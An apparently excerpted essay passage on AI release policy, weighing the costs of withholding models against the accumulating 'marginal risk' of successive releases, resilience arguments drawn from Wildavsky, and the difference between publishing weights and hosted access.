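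Withholding a model has other drawbacks. People who would have used it for medicine or for repairing software have to do without it. The developer may also keep using it internally. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that some researchers think there may be few rules for such use. A withheld model can therefore still cause harm, with fewer outsiders in a position to notice.

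Another argument against withholding is that a competitor will release something similar anyway. Developers sometimes judge a release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what already exists. Stelling and colleagues found clauses allowing such comparisons in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. The reasoning is sound for a single release if the competitor's model is available and equally dangerous. But if every developer compares its new model with the latest rival, each step can look small while the total risk keeps rising. In the hacking example, suppose a rival's published model had already scored 79 percent. The developer could say that its own model, at 80 percent, added almost no risk, although its previous model had scored only 30.

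Van de Poel also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that efforts to prevent every risk can leave people less able to cope with surprises. A hospital that has dealt with small failures in its AI systems may handle a larger one better. This is a good reason to accept minor, recoverable failures, but it doesn't justify risking a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to use the lesson.

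The case for withholding is therefore stronger for weights than for hosted access. A developer that hosts a model can tighten its limits on the day a trigger fires, so it can reasonably go ahead with less certainty than one about to publish the weights.
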